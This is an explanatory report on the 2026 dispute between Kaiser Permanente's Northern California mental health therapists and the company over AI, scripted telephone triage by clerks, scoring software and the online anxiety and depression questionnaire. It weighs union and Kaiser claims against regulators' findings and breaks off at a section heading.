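# The Kaiser Permanente workers' protest against AI: jobs, patient safety and the tools in dispute

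## What the workers demanded in February 2026, and who was involved

Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer and care provider based in Oakland, is California's largest private employer. In early 2026, about 2,400 of its psychologists, therapists and social workers in Northern California were bargaining for a new contract, and they wanted it to limit Kaiser's use of artificial intelligence. The Los Angeles Times covered their campaign on February 6, in a story that KFF Health News' *California Weekly Roundup* (2026) lists under the headline "One of California's First Labor Fights Over AI Is Playing Out at Kaiser". The story also ran in GovTech as *Unions Urge Guardrails as AI Expands in Mental Health and Medical Care*.

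### The demand and Kaiser's reply

The workers, members of the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), asked Kaiser to pledge that it would use AI only to assist them and not to replace them. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a licensed clinical social worker in Oakland who sits on the union's bargaining team, told the Los Angeles Times that Kaiser was "painting a map that would reduce their need for human workers". The workers feared harm to patients as well as layoffs. Marcucci-Morris said the consequences had been "grave" when AI made mistakes, though the story contains no example.

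According to the same story, Kaiser was already using several AI tools: software that transcribes visits and drafts notes, a system that predicts which hospital patients might get sicker, and mental health apps for members, at least one of them with a chatbot. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March that Kaiser did not use AI to deliver therapy. The union worried that the technology would become good enough to tempt the company to use it for therapy. In KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist’s Job?*, a podcast episode from before the February story, Marcucci-Morris said many members were afraid that note-taking tools and automated intake would lead to "chat-based mental health care".

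Working time was also an issue. Emma Olsen, a Kaiser psychiatrist and union steward in Vallejo, told Insurance Journal that managers wanted clinicians to spend less time on notes and answering patients' messages so that they would see people "back to back to back". An hour that software saves on paperwork could go to rest or more careful work, but it could equally go to another patient, so the time-saving argument for AI is less reassuring to therapists than it sounds.

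Kaiser spokesperson Candice Lee told the Los Angeles Times by email that "AI does not replace human assessment and care," but that it could support better diagnoses and make better use of clinicians' time. On the contract, Lee said that nobody knew what the future held, and that Kaiser's proposal would commit it to bargain if new AI technologies changed working conditions.

The first answer describes what Kaiser does now, but the therapists wanted a promise about the future. The second does concern the future, but an obligation to bargain guarantees only talks, and the union wanted to rule out replacing therapists. Marcucci-Morris told KQED that Kaiser's negotiators denied any intention to replace therapists but declined to put that in writing because they needed "flexibility". The refusal surprised the northern group because Kaiser had accepted the language for NUHW's Southern California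 members in a contract signed in May 2025.

### An insurer that is also the clinic

Unlike most American health insurers, Kaiser mostly pays its own doctors. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan sells the insurance, Kaiser Foundation Hospitals runs the hospitals, and the Permanente Medical Groups supply the doctors and much of the other care. PLANSPONSOR's *Kaiser to Pay $28M in Mental Health Care Settlement With DOL* puts the combined membership at more than 12.6 million. Over 9 million of those members live in California, where Kaiser has close to 19,000 physicians and more than 180,000 employees.

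A member of another health plan who cannot find a therapist on the insurer's list may see an outside one and claim back part of the fee. Kaiser is a closed system that generally does not reimburse care outside its network, so access problems can be "highly pronounced" for its patients, UCLA professor Mark Peterson said in KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente Back in the Hot Seat Over Mental Health Care*. Kaiser can refer members to outside providers, but it relies heavily on its medical groups to make those referrals. The person or software handling a member's first request for help therefore has unusual influence over the care that member gets.

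### Which unions were bargaining, and which were on strike

When the Los Angeles Times story came out, northern members of the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) were still voting on whether to strike. They had been without a contract since September 2025, and the vote ran from late January to February 21. Ninety-two percent voted to authorize a one-day walkout, according to the union's *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize* (2026). The union called the walkout, which took place on March 18, an unfair labor practice strike, meaning a strike over an employer's alleged breach of labor law and not only over pay or terms.

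The story's references to picket lines and a hunger strike can mislead readers, because the hunger strike and the picket line in the story's photograph belong to an earlier dispute. That dispute involved NUHW's Southern California unit, which also has about 2,400 members and ratified its contract in 2025. Workers held the hunger strike in Los Angeles in 2025 to seek better mental health services. The photograph shows a Los Angeles picket line from October 2024.

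A different union was holding a much larger strike at the same time. On January 26, about 31,000 members of the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals (UNAC/UHCP) walked out at more than two dozen hospitals and clinics in California and Hawaii. They accused Kaiser of refusing to bargain in good faith, as Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026) reported that day.

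The workers' demands were mainly about pay and staffing. The union wanted raises of 25% over four years and Kaiser offered 21.5%, according to Hwang (2026), in *Kaiser strike hits fourth week as 31,000 workers demand higher pay*. Kaiser said its own offer would cost about $2 billion and the union's would cost a further $1 billion. Union leaders pointed to Kaiser's $66 billion in reserves and its 2025 net income of $9.3 billion. They also argued that their members had signed their last contract in 2021, before inflation peaked, and had missed the adjustments that other Kaiser unions later won. Hwang's account of the strike does not mention AI.

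More than 3,000 pharmacy and laboratory workers from the United Food and Commercial Workers joined the strike on February 9, according to KFF Health News' *As Kaiser Strike Gains Steam, New York Nurses Vote*. Courthouse News Service's *Kaiser employees to return to work following weekslong strike* reported that the UNAC/UHCP strikers went back to work on Tuesday, February 24, after four weeks. By then, Kaiser's mental health therapists had just voted to hold their own strike, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning* (2026).

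The two disputes are easy to confuse, partly because both unions represent therapists. UNAC/UHCP represents physical therapists and other rehabilitation staff, while NUHW's therapists treat mental illness and addiction. In March, UNAC/UHCP's members ratified a contract that runs to September 30, 2029. A Bay City News report by Russell described the vote as the end of a long-running dispute at Kaiser, but the photograph above it showed NUHW members picketing over AI on March 18. The contract covered only UNAC/UHCP, and the mental health workers in the photograph still had no contract in July.

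UNAC/UHCP belongs to the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which bargains nationally for about 62,000 Kaiser workers. The Alliance took a different approach to AI, and *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the agreement it reached with Kaiser in 2025. The wish for protection extended well beyond the therapists. While Kaiser was negotiating a contract for more than 60,000 staff around the country, hundreds of workers marched in Honolulu for job protections against AI, among other demands, according to *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections* in Becker's Hospital Review.

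The California Nurses Association (CNA) represents about 25,000 Kaiser nurses and began its own contract talks in the summer of 2026. Members who answer patients' calls for medical advice objected to the software that monitors them, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026).

### Kaiser's record on mental health care

The therapists' warnings about patient safety carried more weight because regulators had already penalized Kaiser over mental health care, more than once. In 2014 California fined it $4 million over long waits between therapy appointments, according to a CalMatters report in the Piedmont Exedra. (KFF Health News dates the fine to 2013, and adds that Kaiser had given patients inaccurate information and tracked its appointment data improperly.)

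In the next, much larger case, the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), the state's health plan regulator, investigated Kaiser after complaints about its behavioral health care jumped in 2021. In October 2023, Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine, the largest the DMHC had ever imposed, and to invest another $150 million in mental health care across California. Besides long waits, the DMHC found too few facilities for patients who need intensive treatment, weak oversight of the medical groups, and failures to refer patients outside the network when nobody inside it was available. The DMHC did not approve Kaiser's plan for the $150 million until June 2026, according to its *Kaiser Permanente Community Behavioral Health Initiative*.

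The third case was resolved in the same week as the Los Angeles Times story. Kaiser's chief financial officer signed a settlement with the federal government on February 6, and the US Department of Labor announced it on February 10. Kaiser must pay at least $28.3 million to reimburse members who had to find mental health or addiction treatment outside its network, plus a $2.8 million penalty. The department alleged that Kaiser's provider network was inadequate and that Kaiser had used patients' answers to questionnaires "to improperly prevent patients from receiving care".

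That second allegation bears directly on the argument over automated tools, though Kaiser conceded less than the department alleged. The US Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) concerns a "behavioral health index", a score that Kaiser calculated from questions patients answered at intake, before therapy sessions, or both. The questions covered well-being, depression, anxiety and daily functioning. Kaiser acknowledged that for at least part of the period under investigation its monitoring was too weak, so providers "may have been permitted" to rely on the scores when deciding how much care a patient needed and whether treatment was working. It did not admit that the scores had kept any particular patient from treatment. Under the settlement, the treating clinician must decide the level and length of care, and Kaiser may not let providers base either decision solely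 on the score.

The agreement also covers a second tool, the e-visit, an online questionnaire that ends in advice or a referral. Kaiser must notify members who completed an e-visit, received only self-help or educational material with no contact details for booking an appointment, and then had no appointment within three months. Members who paid for outside care because they could not get suitable care from Kaiser may be able to claim money back. The settlement treats the notified members as people who may have gone without care they needed, but a notice does not establish that the e-visit misjudged anyone.

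AI appears nowhere in the body of the agreement. Kaiser replied publicly that the settlement "does not involve current practices or issues", since the department's review covered a period ending in 2023. Kaiser's statement that no AI was involved concerns the e-visits. According to San Jose Inside, Kaiser says these "Digital Automated Screenings" are not AI and do not diagnose patients or make treatment decisions. The Labor Department did not rule on that point.

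Kaiser blames much of its record on a staff shortage. It told Becker's Behavioral Health (*Kaiser to pay $28.3M in parity settlement*) that mental health visits doubled over six years while qualified clinicians were scarce, and that a ten-week strike by its therapists in 2022 made matters worse. Kaiser says it has spent more than $2 billion on mental health facilities and provider networks since 2020, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff on March 16 that it had increased the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% in five years.

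Kaiser also says it now consistently offers urgent appointments within 48 hours and others within ten business days, as state rules require. NUHW's president, Sophia Mendoza, disputed this in Word & Brown's *Kaiser Permanente, DoL Reach Settlement Over Mental Health Access* (2026), saying therapists still report understaffing and long waits. NUHW was not neutral, since it was bargaining with Kaiser at the time, but its allegations had helped set off the federal investigation, which ended with Kaiser admitting failures of oversight.

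NUHW says Kaiser has agreed to pay over $230 million in "penalties" since 2023. The total is right, but only about $52.8 million of it is penalties. The rest is $150 million in investment and $28.3 million in reimbursement for members.

### Triage, algorithms and AI

Much of the argument is about triage, deciding what care a patient needs and how urgently. Therapists told a San Francisco hearing in 2026 that until 2023 Kaiser had teams of licensed clinicians do this. The clinicians took a short history by phone, screened for self-harm and gave a preliminary diagnosis. The union says most of the work has since gone to the e-visit and to telephone service representatives, the unlicensed clerical workers who answer calls and book appointments.

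None of that necessarily involves AI in the everyday sense. An algorithm is any fixed procedure for turning inputs into an output. For example, a hypothetical questionnaire scores each answer from zero to three, adds up the points, offers a self-help app to anyone who scores under five and books a therapist for anyone over fifteen. A person sets the cutoffs, the same answers always produce the same result, and anyone with the scoring sheet can check it by hand. The result can still be badly wrong, for instance when a patient plays down the symptoms, as Marcucci-Morris says people with depression commonly do.

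AI that learns from data derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. To build a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, developers give a program thousands of past records along with what happened to each patient, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as it can. Reading the resulting rule may not reveal how good it is, so the developers have to test it on patients whose records weren't used in training.

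People on the union's side often don't distinguish between these. Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that patients were arriving sicker because "the app, AI, an algorithm, or an unlicensed telephone operator" had wrongly classified them as able to wait. Those could be four different sources of error, each needing its own evidence and probably its own remedy. Kaiser has said little about which category the e-visit belongs to. KQED describes an algorithm that produces a score and recommends a next step, which sounds like a fixed procedure, but when CalMatters asked, Kaiser's spokesperson gave no details of the technology.

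What Kaiser calls the screening makes little difference to the union's main complaint about triage because, as a statement from the National Union of Healthcare Workers put it in March, "it's not a human being". The label could matter a lot for the contract, though, because a clause that restricts only "AI" might not cover the e-visit if it really is a fixed scoring procedure.

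## Telephone triage by clerical staff following a script

In January 2024, Kaiser replaced licensed clinicians with clerks on its Northern California mental health phone line. The most detailed account of the old and new systems is a complaint that NUHW (2025) sent to the DMHC in July 2025. It includes photographs of the clerks' scripts, which whistleblowers had given to the union. Kaiser denies that the clerks do triage but confirms that they ask callers screening questions.

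### The old call and the new one

Callers used to reach a triage clinician, typically a psychologist, clinical social worker or marriage and family therapist with extra training for the job. New triage clinicians spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague take calls, then took calls while the colleague observed. NUHW says they generally needed a year to become fully competent.

During a call of 10 to 15 minutes, sometimes longer, the clinician took a history, checked for risk of harm and chose the next step. Clinicians could also notice a caller's tone of voice and rhythm of speech. When a parent called about a child, they could ask about changes in sleep, appetite or activity that the parent might not have thought worth mentioning. They explained how Kaiser's system worked, since a patient might deal with several people before treatment began.

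Callers now reach a telephone service representative who works from home for a virtual call center. The job requires a high school diploma. The representative asks one to four questions from a branching script. The call typically takes less than three minutes. Kaiser first used this system only for new patients, then added returning patients in February 2025.

The representative first asks adults whether they have had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else, now or in the last five days, and also asks about anxiety and depression. Callers who say either is a concern answer further questions about the past two weeks, taken from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire for depression symptoms. One version of the script includes a question about voices telling the caller to hurt someone. Parents answer separate questions about suicidal thoughts, self-injury, harm to others and abuse.

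The representative records the answers in the patient's medical record and then sends the caller down one of several routes:

- **The regional triage center.** Representatives must immediately transfer anyone who reports thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Licensed therapists, working remotely, take over from there.
- **An urgent appointment within 48 hours.** Representatives have booked these since April 2025, for callers who seem at risk but not in immediate crisis. A manager in Oakland told staff that a caller could get one by reporting feeling worse or by asking for one.
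- **A routine first appointment within ten business days**, at a local clinic or by video.
- **An outside company**, such as AbleTo, Grow Therapy, Two Chairs or, for children, Little Otter. Kaiser's own rules reserve this route for mild to moderate symptoms.
- **Another Kaiser service**, such as the addiction department, a health education class or ADAPT, a program of short virtual therapy sessions for depression and anxiety.

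Licensed clinicians still do some telephone triage, but callers reach one only if they answer a scripted question in a certain way. NUHW says no clinician reviews the representatives' other decisions. It also objects to the urgent route because a patient who may be at risk can wait up to two days without a clinician first checking that waiting is safe.

### Southern California's scoring software

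Kaiser began a similar change in Southern California in 2019, and software plays a clearer part there. According to a complaint NUHW (2025) filed in April 2025, a clerk asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms, suicidal and homicidal thoughts and past treatment, and types the answers into Tridiuum, a program now owned by Lucet. The program calculates an acuity score, which rates how serious the patient's condition is and guides the clerk's booking. NUHW says these calls take under five minutes.

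A Kaiser slide reproduced in the complaint describes a built-in "logic and algorithm" that identifies how acute the patient's condition is and "prompts call center agent to book with the appropriate provider". In training material from November 2024, Kaiser tells clerks to put psychiatric patients through the screener before booking them with its own therapists, unless the patient is four or younger or declines the questions. Depending on the result, the clerk offers an outside provider, ADAPT or Kaiser's internal services.

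The score sets a default that patients can override. They can refuse the outside option and ask to stay with Kaiser's own therapists, and the clerk then records the appointment they turned down. In practice this may not protect people much, because a first-time caller has little reason to know that the default is wrong for them.

NUHW doesn't explain how the software weights each answer or where the cutoffs lie. It says the software uses a Behavioral Health Index, which is also the name of the score at issue in Kaiser's settlement with the Labor Department. When Kaiser Permanente announced Tridiuum for Northern California, it described the program as an iPad survey that would score patients' progress over time and help therapists make treatment decisions. Unlike a therapist, who can ask the patient about a surprising score, a clerk lacks the clinical training to question it.

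Lucet's role is also unclear. NUHW says the company both supplies the software and treats patients the software sends to outside providers, which would give it a financial interest in the result. *Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks* (Anderson, 2025) reports that a Lucet spokesperson denied the company was a provider in Kaiser's external network. Yet in its training slides, Kaiser repeatedly tells clerks to offer patients a "LUCET provider". Lucet did not tell Anderson what the relationship was.

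### The cases therapists collected

NUHW says that between January and July 2025, therapists in Northern California reported more than 70 examples of the new system leading to bad outcomes for patients. The July complaint describes one patient's case in detail.

The patient, an adult new to Kaiser, called for help about a week after attempting suicide by overdose. The representative asked about thoughts of self-harm in the past five days. The patient reported none, and the representative booked a routine appointment more than a week away. At that appointment the patient had active suicidal thoughts, and within minutes the therapist placed them on an involuntary 72-hour psychiatric hold. An ambulance took the patient to an emergency room, and the patient was then hospitalized.

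This is fairly good evidence that the script can fail dangerously. The therapist reported the case almost immediately, on a form that union members use to tell management about unsafe conditions. The error is also easy to explain, since the representative seems to have done exactly what the script required. A question about past suicide attempts would probably have revealed the patient's risk, whoever asked it, but a trained clinician would have been more likely to ask it unprompted.

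In the other cases NUHW describes, representatives missed addictions, so patients waited up to ten business days for a therapist who could only refer them to the addiction department. Representatives also sent severely ill patients to outside companies, which sent them back to Kaiser. Therapists did first appointments with patients who had eating disorders, psychosis or cognitive disorders and needed a specialist. Some callers mistook the representatives, who introduce themselves as "Mental Health Representatives", for therapists and recounted past abuse at length to people not trained to respond. Other callers never learned how to complete a required online form.

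These problems differ greatly in seriousness, and NUHW does not say how many of the 70 belong to each type, so the overdose case could be one of many emergencies or the worst case on a list of mostly delays and confusion.

In the Southern California complaint, NUHW alleges that the system routinely books patients who score 3 or more on the Columbia scale, a standard five-point measure of suicidal thinking, into non-urgent ADAPT appointments. It gives no figure for how often this happens. A score of 3 means the patient has thought about a method but has no specific plan and does not intend to act. ADAPT offers about eight sessions of 20 to 30 minutes and excludes people at acute risk of suicide. Deciding whether a patient who scores 3 is at acute risk takes clinical judgment, which is a reason to involve a clinician.

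Zhane Sandoval, a psychiatric counselor in the program, said in a statement that it was "frighteningly common" to meet patients far too ill for the program, as reported in Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025). Sandoval was on hunger strike outside Kaiser's Los Angeles hospital that week.

According to the union, a triage error can take a month to correct. The therapist discovers it at the first full assessment, about two weeks after the call. If that therapist can't treat the condition, the patient often waits another two weeks to see someone else, tells the whole story again and pays for a second appointment.

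### What therapists have told reporters

Therapists in Northern California have given similar accounts to journalists. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, Marcucci-Morris, the social worker on NUHW's bargaining team, said that "unlicensed lay operators following a script" now do the screening she used to do, except when patients use the e-visit. Kaiser moved her from triage to other duties in May 2025.

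*Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) includes more accounts. Its nonprofit publisher, Capital & Main, discloses that it receives money from both NUHW and CNA. Harimandir Khalsa, who still works as a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, said that as many as a third of her nearly two dozen daily triage calls were with patients who had struggled to get appropriate care. She said she had seen delays of weeks and cases in which the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic pain program, said some patients she had referred for psychiatric care never heard from anyone, while others ended up in group classes when they needed more.

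These accounts fit the overdose case, but we can infer little from them about how common such errors are. Khalsa's callers are not a random sample, because under the new system a triage clinician mostly hears from people who were transferred or who kept trying. She would hear from many frustrated patients even if the representatives handled most calls well.

Marcucci-Morris's observation that her patients now arrive with more severe symptoms has a similar problem. She told CalMatters that she sees them about two weeks after triage (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). Kaiser's policy is to send people with milder symptoms to outside companies and keep the more serious cases. Even if the representatives followed that policy perfectly, Kaiser's own therapists would see sicker patients on average. The change in her caseload therefore can't establish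 that her complaint is justified. It may well be, since the policy wouldn't explain why someone who needed urgent care had waited two weeks.

### How much the evidence can show

Therapists are best placed to notice a triage error because they meet the patient next. The 70 cases came from therapists whose union was in dispute with Kaiser and had asked without success for talks about the new system. That doesn't make the cases false, but the therapists had a reason to look for errors and none to report calls that had gone well.

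The cases also can't be used to calculate an error rate. NUHW says thousands of people go through the Northern California system each week. If that means 2,000, the lowest possible reading, the representatives would have handled about 56,000 callers in the 28 weeks up to the complaint, or one reported case for every 800 callers. The true rate could easily be many times higher, since NUHW calls the cases "just a snapshot" and some patients with bad experiences presumably gave up before any therapist saw them. Even one missed suicide attempt in several thousand calls would matter, whether or not the new system misses more than the old one.

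Nobody has published an error rate for the old system either. Licensed clinicians also misjudge people over the phone, and with a script, every adult is asked about self-harm, even on busy days. The DMHC reported in February 2025 that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight to ensure that patients received proper screening and treatment for suicide risk. That finding carries more weight than the union's cases because the regulator was not a party to the labor dispute. But the deficiency dates from a 2022 investigation, when clinicians still did telephone triage in Northern California, so it can't show that the clerks made things worse there. Courthouse News noted that the state had not explicitly cited Kaiser for using clerks and algorithms in triage.

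The evidence supports the claim that the new system has missed people who needed urgent help, but it doesn't show how often, or whether the old system did better. It seems likely that ten minutes with a trained clinician would catch more urgent cases than three minutes with a script, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Kaiser's reply, and the data it holds

Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Campini Chambers told Anderson in April 2025 that the union's allegations were "simply false". She said that the clerks' role was "strictly administrative" and that only qualified clinicians carried out clinical assessments. The screening questions, she said, helped direct patients to the "most suitable and efficient type of appointment". She added that clerks were trained to bring in clinical staff when a caller needed immediate care. Kaiser repeated this last point to KQED in July 2026.

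NUHW's own description of the script supports Kaiser's position on emergencies, since representatives must transfer anyone who reports thoughts of self-harm. But this safeguard works only if the caller's answers reveal the emergency, and in the overdose case they did not.

The word "administrative" is harder to defend, because deciding whether a caller will see a therapist in two days or ten is triage in the ordinary sense of the word. A clerk who books whatever the software recommends may not be exercising judgment, but then the judgment comes from the software. According to Kaiser's slide, the software identifies how acute the patient's condition is. NUHW argues that California law reserves the decision for licensed professionals. It also points out that a licensed clinician, not the receptionist, does the triage when a patient first walks into a Kaiser mental health clinic.

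Kaiser and the union also disagree about whether clerks have a time limit on calls. Fred Seavey, NUHW's research director, told Anderson that Kaiser instructs clerks to finish within two and a half minutes. He said therapists' calls used to last up to half an hour, which is longer than the 10 to 15 minutes given in the union's complaints. Campini Chambers said there was no time limit, but that Kaiser tracked average call length for staffing purposes.

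Kaiser could also check whether the script misses patients who need urgent care. Representatives enter callers' answers in the medical record, and a clinician assesses many of the same patients a week or two later. Kaiser could count how many patients given routine appointments turned out to need urgent care, and how many went to an emergency room or attempted suicide while they were waiting. It could then compare these counts with those for 2023, when clinicians took the calls in Northern California. The comparison would need to account for changes in who was calling and for patients who missed their appointments.

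A better test would have licensed clinicians call back a random sample of callers on the same day, without knowing where the representative had sent them, and then compare the two decisions. This would also catch people sent to the triage center who didn't need it, and include people who would otherwise have dropped out. It would take some clinician time for a few weeks, which is not much for a system that handles thousands of callers.

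Kaiser's public replies contain no results of this kind. NUHW says Kaiser refused to hand over the scripts and did not answer its requests for information about the representatives' work. The DMHC could get the data more easily, because Kaiser already sends it quarterly progress reports under the 2023 settlement. NUHW (2026) told the department in July that the practices described in its complaint about telephone triage were "still unaddressed".

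### Whether this is a dispute about AI

Telephone triage by clerical staff is mostly not AI, at least in Northern California. The July 2025 complaint describes representatives reading questions and making decisions from the answers, which they could do from a printed card. NUHW's announcement of the complaint, *Kaiser Permanente patients seeking mental health care throughout California are being triaged*, said that representatives "use an algorithm", but a year later the union described the scripted questions as part of one. NUHW's wording is defensible because a branching script is an algorithm in the broad sense, but it makes the system sound more automated than the original evidence does.

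The software used in Southern California could more reasonably be called AI, though it may still be a fixed scoring rule. Kaiser told Anderson that the screening tool uses neither AI nor large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lucet made a narrower denial, saying that it does not use generative AI or large language models for clinical decisions. That leaves open whether the scoring rule was learned from patient data. Romeo describes the April 2025 complaint as an allegation that Kaiser uses AI to triage patients, but the union wrote "algorithm" in the complaint. Kaiser also told Chatterjee (2026) that it does not use AI to make medical or any other care decisions.

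Whether or not AI was involved, the remedy for most of the harm therapists describe would be a licensed clinician on the phone, or at least a better script and a clinician checking the results. A contract clause that only stopped Kaiser from replacing therapists with AI would probably not have prevented the January 2024 change, because Kaiser gave the calls to other people.

The therapists worry that once Kaiser has reduced a clinical conversation to a few scripted questions, AI could ask them as easily as a clerk. In April 2026 Kaiser confirmed to NPR that it was evaluating products from Limbic to help members get access to care, but said it was not using them at the time. Limbic is a British company whose AI assistants handle patient intake, among other tasks.

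Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin treatment provider, already uses Limbic's intake chatbot. Erin Quinlan, a behavioral specialist there, told Romeo that many patients had arrived in the wrong level of care since Rogers adopted the chatbot, including one at very severe risk of suicide who needed a hospital bed but got outpatient treatment. Rogers says only its licensed clinicians decide where to place patients. This evidence has the same weaknesses as that from Kaiser: Romeo gives no error rates from before or after the change, and Rogers workers in West Allis voted to join NUHW in April 2026.

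## The online questionnaire for anxiety and depression

Kaiser members in Northern California can ask for therapy through the e-visit on Kaiser's website instead of phoning. Kaiser introduced the e-visit in late 2023, shortly before clerks took over the telephone line. The most detailed description of how it works comes from the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026), which wants it stopped. On July 20, 2026, the union sent the DMHC and the US Department of Labor a complaint with screenshots from four runs of the questionnaire. The DMHC is investigating, and told CalMatters that no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over algorithms or AI in behavioral health care.

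### From the warnings to the last question

A member logs in, opens the e-visit tab and picks "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms that also includes "Acne". On the next page, Kaiser says the e-visit is for "non-urgent anxiety and depression concerns only". It tells anyone with a medical or psychiatric emergency to call 911 or go to the nearest hospital, and anyone with thoughts of self-harm, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms to call the local mental health clinic. Kaiser also warns that treatment decisions depend on the member's answers and "can be harmful" if the answers are inaccurate.

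Members therefore do the first round of triage themselves. Most people can probably tell whether they are thinking about suicide, but people with psychosis may not recognize their symptoms. The warnings also don't help members who click past them.

Members who continue must confirm that they live in Northern California and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist. Kaiser tells them that the questionnaire will "provide important health information to your doctor" and that their answers will go into their medical record. They then see up to 15 questions about how often various problems have bothered them over the last two weeks. The choices for each question are "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" and "nearly every day".

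- Page one has four questions, on loss of interest or pleasure, feeling down or hopeless, feeling nervous or on edge, and being unable to stop worrying.
- Page two has six, on sleep, energy, appetite, feeling like a failure, concentration, and moving or speaking unusually slowly or restlessly.
- Page three has five, on worrying about many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and fear that something awful might happen.

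### How the scoring works

Kaiser's questionnaire combines all seven items of the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, with eight of the nine items of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The maximum score is therefore 21 for the anxiety items and 24 for the depression items, compared with 27 for the full PHQ-9.

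Clinicians usually read a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more as mild depression, 10 as moderate, 15 as moderately severe and 20 as severe. On the GAD-7, mild anxiety starts at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15. A patient who answers "several days" to all eight of Kaiser's depression questions scores 8, or mild. Changing two of those answers to "more than half the days" raises the score to 10, or moderate, though the patient may feel much the same.

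That is one reason the union gives for keeping a clinician involved. A score is supposed to be one piece of an assessment that also covers the patient's history, safety and ability to function. Another reason is that the two questionnaires measure only depression and anxiety. A member in a manic episode, for example, could truthfully report trouble sleeping nearly every day, which would add three points to their depression score. Harimandir Khalsa, the Walnut Creek triage clinician, raised a similar case with Romeo about Kaiser's sleep apps. She said "A little app isn't going to help" if someone is awake because of mania.

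### The missing question

The ninth item of the PHQ-9 asks how often the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Kaiser left it out, and none of the 15 remaining questions asks about such thoughts.

The shorter version is an adequate measure of depression. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu et al., 2020) pooled data on 16,742 people from 54 studies and found that scores on the two versions were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.996. At the usual cut point of 10, the eight-item version detected about two percentage points fewer of the people with major depression. Kaiser can reasonably apply the usual cut points to its shortened questionnaire.

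Clinicians ask the ninth question mainly because a patient who says yes may need help that day, not to make the total more accurate. Researchers often drop it from surveys when nobody would be available to respond to a yes. That reasoning suits an anonymous survey better than a health plan with its own triage center.

The e-visit screens for self-harm less well than the telephone script that therapists criticize. Representatives ask every adult caller about self-harm, whereas the e-visit tells members with such thoughts to phone the clinic, leaving them to raise the subject themselves. A direct question online would still miss people who hide their thoughts, but it would identify some people who would tick a box but not make a call.

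### The four test runs

The union's evidence about the results comes from four occasions between April 23 and June 8, 2026. Each time, someone answered the questionnaire so that the scores fell into a different severity range.

| Date in 2026 | Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 | 1, from page one only | 1, from page one only | Stress management support, self-care apps and health classes, with the option of contacting the local clinic |
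| June 1 | 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| April 23 | 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| June 5 | 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

In the lowest-scoring run, the questionnaire ended after the first page. The union labels the anxiety and depression scores "minimal", but each is based on only two questions and has a maximum of six. Those four questions make up the PHQ-4, a published short screen that helps clinicians decide who needs a fuller assessment, so the early stop isn't strange in itself.

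Stopping after page one means that later answers can't correct misleading early ones. The unasked questions carry up to 18 more points for depression and 15 for anxiety, so a patient who scored 1 for each on page one could in principle have reached 19 and 16. Few patients would come close, because low mood and loss of interest are the central symptoms of depression. The questionnaire is more likely to miss someone who plays down feeling hopeless but would readily have admitted to exhaustion and sleepless nights.

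The union overstates the case when it says this test-taker "was denied therapy", because the screen also mentioned contacting the local clinic. The e-visit users in the Labor Department's settlement fared worse, since they got self-help material without any contact details for booking.

### What Meru Health and Two Chairs offer

Meru Health runs a 12-week program. According to Romeo, it includes up to four video or phone sessions with a licensed therapist, and short videos and activities in an app. In both middle runs, the only alternative on the screen was "I do not want to book an appointment".

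This result doesn't fit the simplest version of the union's theory, in which each range of severity leads to its own level of care. The two middle runs led to the same referral, although their scores were seven points apart on depression and six on anxiety, on either side of the important cut point of 10. A patient one point short of moderately severe depression therefore gets the same program as someone with mild symptoms.

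Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland social worker, told Romeo that many of her patients had returned from Meru after three or four weeks in worse shape than when they started. She was most troubled by those who finished all 12 weeks and were more depressed afterward. "It's not weekly therapy," she said. As with telephone triage, she mostly sees patients whose referral failed. Kaiser workers also told Romeo that the apps and programs helped some patients.

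In the severe run, the most informative of the four, the screen listed Two Chairs, another outside company, above Kaiser's own therapists. Kaiser tells its telephone service representatives to reserve outside companies for mild to moderate symptoms, but a different rule may apply online. The screen did not show how soon either appointment would be. Kaiser says members get non-urgent appointments in six days on average, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*.

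Scores of 24 and 21 are the highest possible, and a member gets them only by answering "nearly every day" to all 15 questions. Milder answers seem unlikely to bring faster help, so the e-visit appears to have no route to an urgent appointment unless the software also uses something besides the answers, such as the member's medical record.

Kaiser could reply that this is deliberate, because it tells people with urgent problems not to use the e-visit. A patient with the maximum scores isn't necessarily in danger, but a clinician who heard those 15 answers would want to ask about suicide before leaving the patient to pick a booking link.

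### What four runs cannot settle

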